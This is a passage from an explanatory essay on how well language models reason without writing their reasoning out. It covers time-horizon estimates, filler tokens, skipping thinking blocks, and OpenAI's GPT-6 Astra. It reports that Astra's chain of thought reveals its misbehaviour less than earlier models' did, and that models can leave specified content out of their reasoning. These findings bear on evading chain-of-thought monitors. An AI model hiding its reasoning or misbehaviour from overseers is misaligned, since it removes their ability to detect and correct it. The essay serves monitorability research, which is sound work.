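where t is the time a task takes people, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 minutes and b = 1, the model solves 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 20% of sixteen-minute tasks.

Using results for models from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers predicted that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. These figures imply that time horizons double every year to year and a half. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results from the same tasks for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The best guess for its time horizon was 15 to 40 minutes, a level the researchers had predicted was years away.

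Astra's largest gains were on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as following a chain of entries through a list, working out causes and effects, and inferring the rule behind a set of coloured grids. It also did much better on Sally-Anne problems, which involve predicting where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were away.

The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. If the longest tasks take people five minutes, the curve above predicts 86% success on them for a model with a 30-minute horizon and 92% for one with a 60-minute horizon. A small error in the measured success rate can therefore double or halve the estimate. The researchers tried adding longer tasks, and also leaving out benchmarks where performance did not vary between questions.

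| Estimate for GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning | Human time |
|---|---|
| *Think Fast* tasks, best guess | 15–40 minutes |
| *Think Fast* tasks, full range | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| *Think Fast* short tasks, without saturated benchmarks | 9.2 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, mathematics only, by September | 30 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, mathematics, December | About 40 minutes |

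*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* acknowledges that the 9.2-minute figure is probably too low, because the estimate excludes the benchmarks on which Astra did best. The figure is still above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

The December figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release. It published its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. No model that AISI had tested before got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties they track have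 changed faster than they expected.

Both studies therefore point to a large jump, but "40 minutes" is how long the problem takes a person. A student may spend most of that time on long multiplications and false starts, while a model can do many small calculations in parallel, or recall a theorem that the student has to rediscover. So two problems that each take a person 40 minutes can require very different amounts of computation from a model.

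### Repeating the question

Some of this ability depends on how much text the network receives, even if the model writes nothing. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that recent models did better at mathematics without reasoning when the prompt contained filler or several copies of the problem. One set of 3,000 generated problems used expressions like this one, where // means dividing and rounding down:

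(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The innermost product is −805. Dividing it by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, and subtracting −1,901 from it gives the answer, 2,034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, but the network can compute the 133 at any point before the last one.

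Repeating the problem probably helps because the network processes the start of the first copy without access to the rest of the problem, but can use the whole problem while processing the second copy. Like the rows of dots, repetition lets the network do more computation in parallel but doesn't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

The gain from filler tokens may instead have come from the prompt, which told the model that the extra tokens gave it space to process the problem. That description may have prompted a more careful answer. An experimenter could test this by keeping the same tokens and describing them as a distraction. If the gain disappeared, it would have come from the instruction.

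### Skipping the thinking block

An older experiment, reported in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025), removed less text than the paper's title suggests, although it seemed to show that reasoning models hardly needed their reasoning. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1. The model normally writes a long exploratory passage, then a tidy solution. The researchers filled in the exploratory part with a single sentence to mark the thinking as finished, and the model went straight to the solution.

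That solution still contained written steps. Replies were 2.0 to 5.1 times shorter than usual, depending on the test, except on a programming test, where the method barely shortened them. The experiment therefore removed the search, backtracking and checking, but left a chain of thought in place.

With one attempt per problem, skipping the thinking block made no difference on two sets of formal proofs but lowered accuracy on the other five tests. The stronger results came from many attempts. Ma and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct,

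pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 3 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 30%, but pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. At the largest number of attempts on each test, 16 to 64, the model did as well without the thinking block as with it.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody knows which attempt was right, so getting a usable answer requires a way to choose among the attempts. For formal proofs, a program can check every attempt, and generating many short proofs in parallel beat ordinary thinking while taking a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens. For other problems, the researchers picked the answer in which the model was most confident, which worked well on some tests, including a set of olympiad mathematics problems. But when a program chooses the answer, the model only has to propose options. The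 program compares them with the goal, which is the part that matters most for deliberation.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods under the same token limit. With 700 tokens on problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking block and 28.9% with it. A program forced an answer when the tokens ran out, so the thinking model must often have had to answer before it finished reasoning. With about 3,500 tokens, the model scored higher with thinking on single attempts.

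Even without the thinking block, the model did much better on the AIME competitions and on programming than Qwen's ordinary instruction-trained model of the same design. Training on long reasoning had evidently improved the model's short solutions too.

### Why the ability grows

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) found that the ability to reason without text improved with lower base-model perplexity and with some architectural changes.

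A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4. This means that, on average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

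Models that predict text better can plausibly do more reasoning without writing it out, because writers leave out most of their working. A timetable might list a train that leaves at 9:40, takes 85 minutes and arrives at 11:05. To predict "11:05" reliably, a model has to do the addition before the token appears. Training on ordinary text therefore constantly rewards unwritten calculation, before anyone trains the model to write out its reasoning.

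draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning. A correlation can't separate perplexity from whatever lowered it, such as a larger network or better training data. But all of these usually improve together, so the ability should keep growing as developers build better base models, even if none of them aims for it.

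Wang and colleagues also studied how well a model can control its reasoning text, for instance by leaving something out when instructed. They found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could both increase this control. In March, OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite for two families of open-weight models. Control rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more training after the base stage. The effect of this later training may depend on what it rewards and which text it uses. AISI's results partly agree with both studies. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

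A model's control over its written reasoning is evidence about whether its computation depends on that text. If a model can omit a step on request and still get the answer that depends on it, it didn't need to write the step. If it gets the answer wrong whenever it omits the step, the text was probably necessary.

### GPT-6 Astra

These questions are most pressing for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and much of what people say about it is inference. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This score is for the model as people use it, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can do without writing its reasoning.

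OpenAI has also reported that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought reveals this less than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this finding from the system card, the document OpenAI publishes about a model's testing. Raschka, who writes about language model design, notes that the card mostly connects the decrease with shorter and less informative text.

Shortly before Astra's release, Fortune (2026) described reports that part of the model uses looped layers, which the network runs more than once for each token. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that the trend towards less informative reasoning text doesn't depend on changes of architecture. Raschka considers looping highly likely, but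 points out that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement about depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* uses the same statement to guess that Astra loops three or four times.

If Pachocki's figure is right, a token in Astra passes through at most about twice as many successive calculations as one in GPT-4. Writing just ten tokens multiplies this depth by about ten, so the depth added by looping can't have replaced much written reasoning. The jump in what Astra can do without written reasoning must then come largely from better use of a similar depth, which points to training.

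*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers have nevertheless concluded that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The removal tests show that it can do this, but not that it does so in ordinary use, when it is free to write. Raschka observes that Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but doesn't necessarily write less at each effort level. He thinks it needs fewer tokens because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people would conclude from this that Sol leaves reasoning out of its visible text.

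Astra also still writes out its reasoning when a task is new and takes many turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra turned each game's workings into logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. Determining whether Astra needed the shorthand would require testing it on the same games with the shorthand removed.

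### Trained skill or deliberation inside the network

When a model solves a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, it may be using a trained skill, in which the network recognises the kind of problem and applies a method that leads straight to the answer, as when a chess master sees the right move at a glance. Or the model may be deliberating inside the network, working out what several options would lead to and choosing one by comparing the results with the goal, as when a chess master silently compares three lines of play.

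Unfamiliar problems provide some evidence of whether a model has learned a narrow skill or a general internal procedure. The depth of the calculation doesn't distinguish the two, and neither does the fact that training produced the ability. A narrow skill should fail when the form of a problem is new, even if the number of steps stays the same, while a general procedure should fail when there are too many steps. Subramani tested Astra without written reasoning on questions that require linking several facts in a row, choosing examples that Sol answered badly. Astra was good at some, fair at others and bad at the rest. These results fit either explanation until someone sorts the failures by familiarity and number of steps. That would need questions with two, four and six links, some built from well-known facts and some from invented ones supplied in the prompt.

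Another way to separate recall from calculation is to give the network more depth while keeping its parameters fixed. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which reusing layers left the amount a model could memorise almost unchanged but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. In another experiment, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters stopped improving after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but gained from further loops on GSM8K and on programming. So the network uses extra depth to calculate, and for some problems a stored answer isn't enough. But a drilled routine with many steps would also benefit from more loops.

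Changing the goal would test deliberation more directly. In the game with two lists of cup swaps, researchers could change the winning cup and make the model name a list immediately. If its choices follow the change on unfamiliar lists, they depend on both the goal and where each list leads. This still wouldn't show how the network chooses, since it may have learned a general rule that takes the winning cup as an input.

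The most decisive evidence would therefore come from inside the network. Researchers could look for activity that represents where the ball ends up under each list, including the one the model rejects, then swap the two results and leave everything else unchanged. If the model is comparing results, its choice should reverse. If the swap has no effect, that representation probably plays no part in the choice. Probes detect early commitment in other models, but that is not enough evidence of a comparison because it concerns only the answer the model is going to give.

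Internal deliberation, if it exists, may not resemble a written train of thought. A network with a fixed number of layers can examine many options at once but can follow each one for only a limited number of steps. It would compare two options side by side, whereas a person would trace one and then the other. Practice may also reduce how much a model has to compare, because it can handle part of the problem by skill. A chess master, for example, considers only three moves because experience has ruled out the others.

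Until someone makes such measurements, experiments on the text can miss deliberation that happens inside the model. If researchers delete a model's reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may have responded out of habit, or it may have weighed the options internally and written an account of it afterwards. This ambiguous result will become more common as base models improve, because fewer problems will be hard enough to require text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to reason in words and merely tending to do so, and researchers have to draw that distinction again for each new model.

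Even text that clearly affects the answer may record only the outcome of a choice. If the model in the base-16 problem compared converting to decimal with other plans, it may have done so in the forward passes that produced the decision. Editing the text could not change a comparison made there.
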